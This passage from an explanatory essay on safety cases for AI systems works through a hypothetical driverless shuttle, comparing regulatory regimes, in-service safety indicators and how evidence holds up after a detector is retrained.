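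Accident statistics are unlikely to show whether safety cases reduce accidents. Suppose an industry averages two major accidents a decade and then introduces safety cases. Even if they have no effect, the industry has a 41% chance of one accident or none in the next decade, so it would be hard to distinguish luck from a real halving of the rate. Industries also tend to introduce safety cases together with other reforms, often after a disaster, so an improvement could have several causes.

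Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" for AMLAS, mostly for supervised learning, in which developers train a network on labelled examples. Engineers have applied it to sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and, in a study independent of the method's developers, emergency braking for pedestrians. These projects show that engineers can follow the method, but not that the resulting systems cause less harm.

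Researchers could test the review process much more easily than they could measure its effect on accidents. They could plant known flaws in realistic safety cases, as in the fragment above, and compare how many flaws groups of reviewers find with and without searching for defeaters. A method that doesn't help reviewers find planted flaws probably won't help them find real ones.

### What different sectors require

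Several sectors have added rules for AI to their existing assurance systems, and the rules differ in what they cover and how binding they are.

| Sector | Document | What the developer provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, whole system | UL 4600 | A safety case that addresses a long list of topics, with indicators to monitor it in use | Published in 2020; voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it |
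| Vehicles, AI components | ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument for the AI, with requirements for its data, development and monitoring | Published in 2024 as a specification, a step below a full international standard |
| Aviation | EUROCAE's standard for machine-learned equipment; EASA's specifications for trustworthy AI | Evidence about the learning process and the data, added to the usual evidence for aircraft equipment | The standard is in draft, due on 31 December; EASA's specifications are proposals |
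| Medical devices in the United States | FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans | A list of planned changes, the tests each must pass and an assessment of their effects | Final guidance since December 2024 |

UL 4600 does not set a minimum level of driving safety. The manufacturer has to define acceptable risk and defend that definition, so two vehicles could conform to the standard with different safety targets. The town therefore has to check the safety target in the shuttle's safety case as well as the certificate.

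The FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, has gone furthest in dealing with updates. If it approves a change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application, as long as they pass the agreed tests. For example, a maker of X-ray software might get permission in advance to retrain it on images from new hospitals. The plan cannot cover a change that nobody foresaw. The FDA has also asked makers of infusion pumps for safety cases, so change control plans and safety cases can coexist.

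### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted for two closely related texts on automated driving, because its members belong to two different treaties. Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, in which a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other countries that apply the same regulation recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also suits countries that don't require approval before sale, such as the United States. Each country has to write this second regulation into national law before it takes effect there.

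Both texts contain few fixed tests. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass or fail criteria, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the safety management must be audited and that test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria.

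Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations announced a six-month period for objections, which runs until late January 2027. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object by then, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect on the same day. A government can also decline to apply it.

Experts are already discussing gaps in the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper from September that found some requirements had no matching assessment method and some assessments had no matching requirement. A Japanese paper raises the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task from perception to decision. Such a model has no separate object list for a guard or an investigator to examine. These gaps matter more in a regulation that depends on a safety case, because an authority without a clear assessment method may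 check only that the document exists, as the Nimrod's auditors did.

### Prior approval and self-certification

American manufacturers normally certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate afterwards. *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) compares two companies whose robotaxis have no steering wheel. Amazon's Zoox petitioned for an exemption and in July received approval for a limited commercial service. Tesla certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs itself, without a petition, and NHTSA has opened an investigation into how it did so. The dispute is over whether manufacturers can self-certify a car that lacks controls mentioned in the standards. NHTSA is already proposing to drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only a computer can drive.

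The Cybercab dispute is about missing equipment, so its outcome will show little about how well the car drives. NHTSA is also collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

Under prior approval, somebody outside the company examines the evidence before the public bears the risk. An assessor with access to both logs would have found the flaw in the shuttle's fragment before the first passenger boarded. Under self-certification, it might have come to light only after a collision, or never. But an authority can examine only the evidence it receives and has the skill to understand, and a slow approval process can delay repairs as well as dangerous products. Prior approval seems the better choice for a service on public streets, where people have not agreed to take part in a trial, provided that the authority can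 demand the logs. Under either route, the claims still need to be checked once the vehicles are in use.

### Checking the claims in service

A safety performance indicator is a measurement, taken while the system is in use, with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The shuttle's most important indicator could count how often the backup brakes for a person the detector has not confirmed. The fleet has about 20,000 relevant encounters in three months, so a detector at its limit of one missed person in 10,000 would produce two such events on average. The operator might set the threshold at five. A detector at its limit would reach that threshold in about one three-month period in 20. If its miss rate tripled, it would have a 71% chance of reaching the threshold in the first three months.

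The safety case should also state what happens then. The shuttles might slow to 10 km/h wherever people are near the road until the engineers have found the cause. If nobody agrees on the response in advance, the operator will be tempted to explain the fifth event away.

Waiting for misses is slow, so engineers also use leading indicators, which count less serious events. Suppose the detector normally confirms one person in 200 too late, when they are less than 15 metres away. That gives about 100 late confirmations a quarter, and a threshold of 125 would usually reveal a rise of a third. But late confirmations are useful only if they rise and fall with misses, and they don't include people the detector never registers.

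The European Commission has presented research on this question to the UN group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the research used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. The gap to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Judged by the gap, a randomly chosen crash would look more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. Most alarms would still be false, because normal driving is far more common than crashes. The recordings also come from human drivers, and an automated vehicle may have different warning signs.

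Some changes require judgement more than counting. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks whether the component still meets its requirements, from offline monitoring, which checks whether those requirements are still right. In one project, a new hazard emerged only after hospitals began using software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. The software could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the developers had to reopen their hazard analysis.

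A gradual change in the shuttle's passengers could have a similar effect. Suppose the detector misses one wheelchair user in 250 and about one other person in 12,500. While one person in 200 uses a wheelchair, the overall miss rate is just within the limit of one in 10,000. If a care home opens on the route and the share of wheelchair users rises to one in 50, the overall rate rises by more than half, although the detector has not changed. The expected number of backup events rises from 2.0 to 3.2 a quarter, but the count in any one quarter still has only a 21% chance of reaching the threshold of five. Somebody at the operating company therefore has to notice the planning application for the care home.

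### How much evidence survives retraining

When the engineers retrain the detector, parts of the safety case become out of date. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose sorting the claims after each change into valid, invalid and uncertain, and planning new evidence for the last two. They cite a survey that found the upkeep of safety cases to be largely manual, costly and prone to error. For a detector retrained on extra night-time images, the sorting might go like this:

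| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions and hazard analysis | Valid if the shuttles' route, speed and hours stay the same |
| Checks on the original images | Valid, but the new images need the same checks |
| Internal tests and verification of the detector | Invalid for the new version |
| Proof that the braking controller stops in time | Valid, because the controller has not changed; its assumptions about the detector need new tests |
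| 3,000 staged tests of the guard | Uncertain |
| Trials of the remote operators | Valid if their screen shows the same information |
| The fleet's accident record | Useful background, but it belongs to the old version |

The guard's test results are now uncertain, even though the guard hasn't changed, because the engineers staged the tests in proportion to the old detector's misses. If the new version finds most of the people in dark coats, those it still misses may be harder for the guard as well. The guard could then fail in a larger share of the cases it has to handle while the system as a whole becomes safer. The engineers have to collect the new version's misses and compare them with the old ones before they can reuse the results.

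Verification is the largest expense, but it becomes cheaper once the system is in service. The operator can save a few seconds of video from every encounter and replay the recordings to a new version in hours. To keep the test independent, the operator might withhold every second day's recordings from the developers. The fleet would then add 40,000 withheld encounters a year. Verifying each update requires 30,000 withheld encounters that no earlier version's developers have learned from, so the operator could properly verify a new detector about once every nine months.

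That limit rules out the weekly updates common at software companies, at least for the detector. It does not apply to a change that the guard makes harmless, or to a map correction that engineers can check directly. An operator could agree these kinds of change with the authority in advance, as the FDA allows for medical devices. The shuttle's operator at least decides when its detector changes. Lee and colleagues point out that a product built on another company's language model may change without notice, leaving its owner with a safety case for a version that no longer exists.
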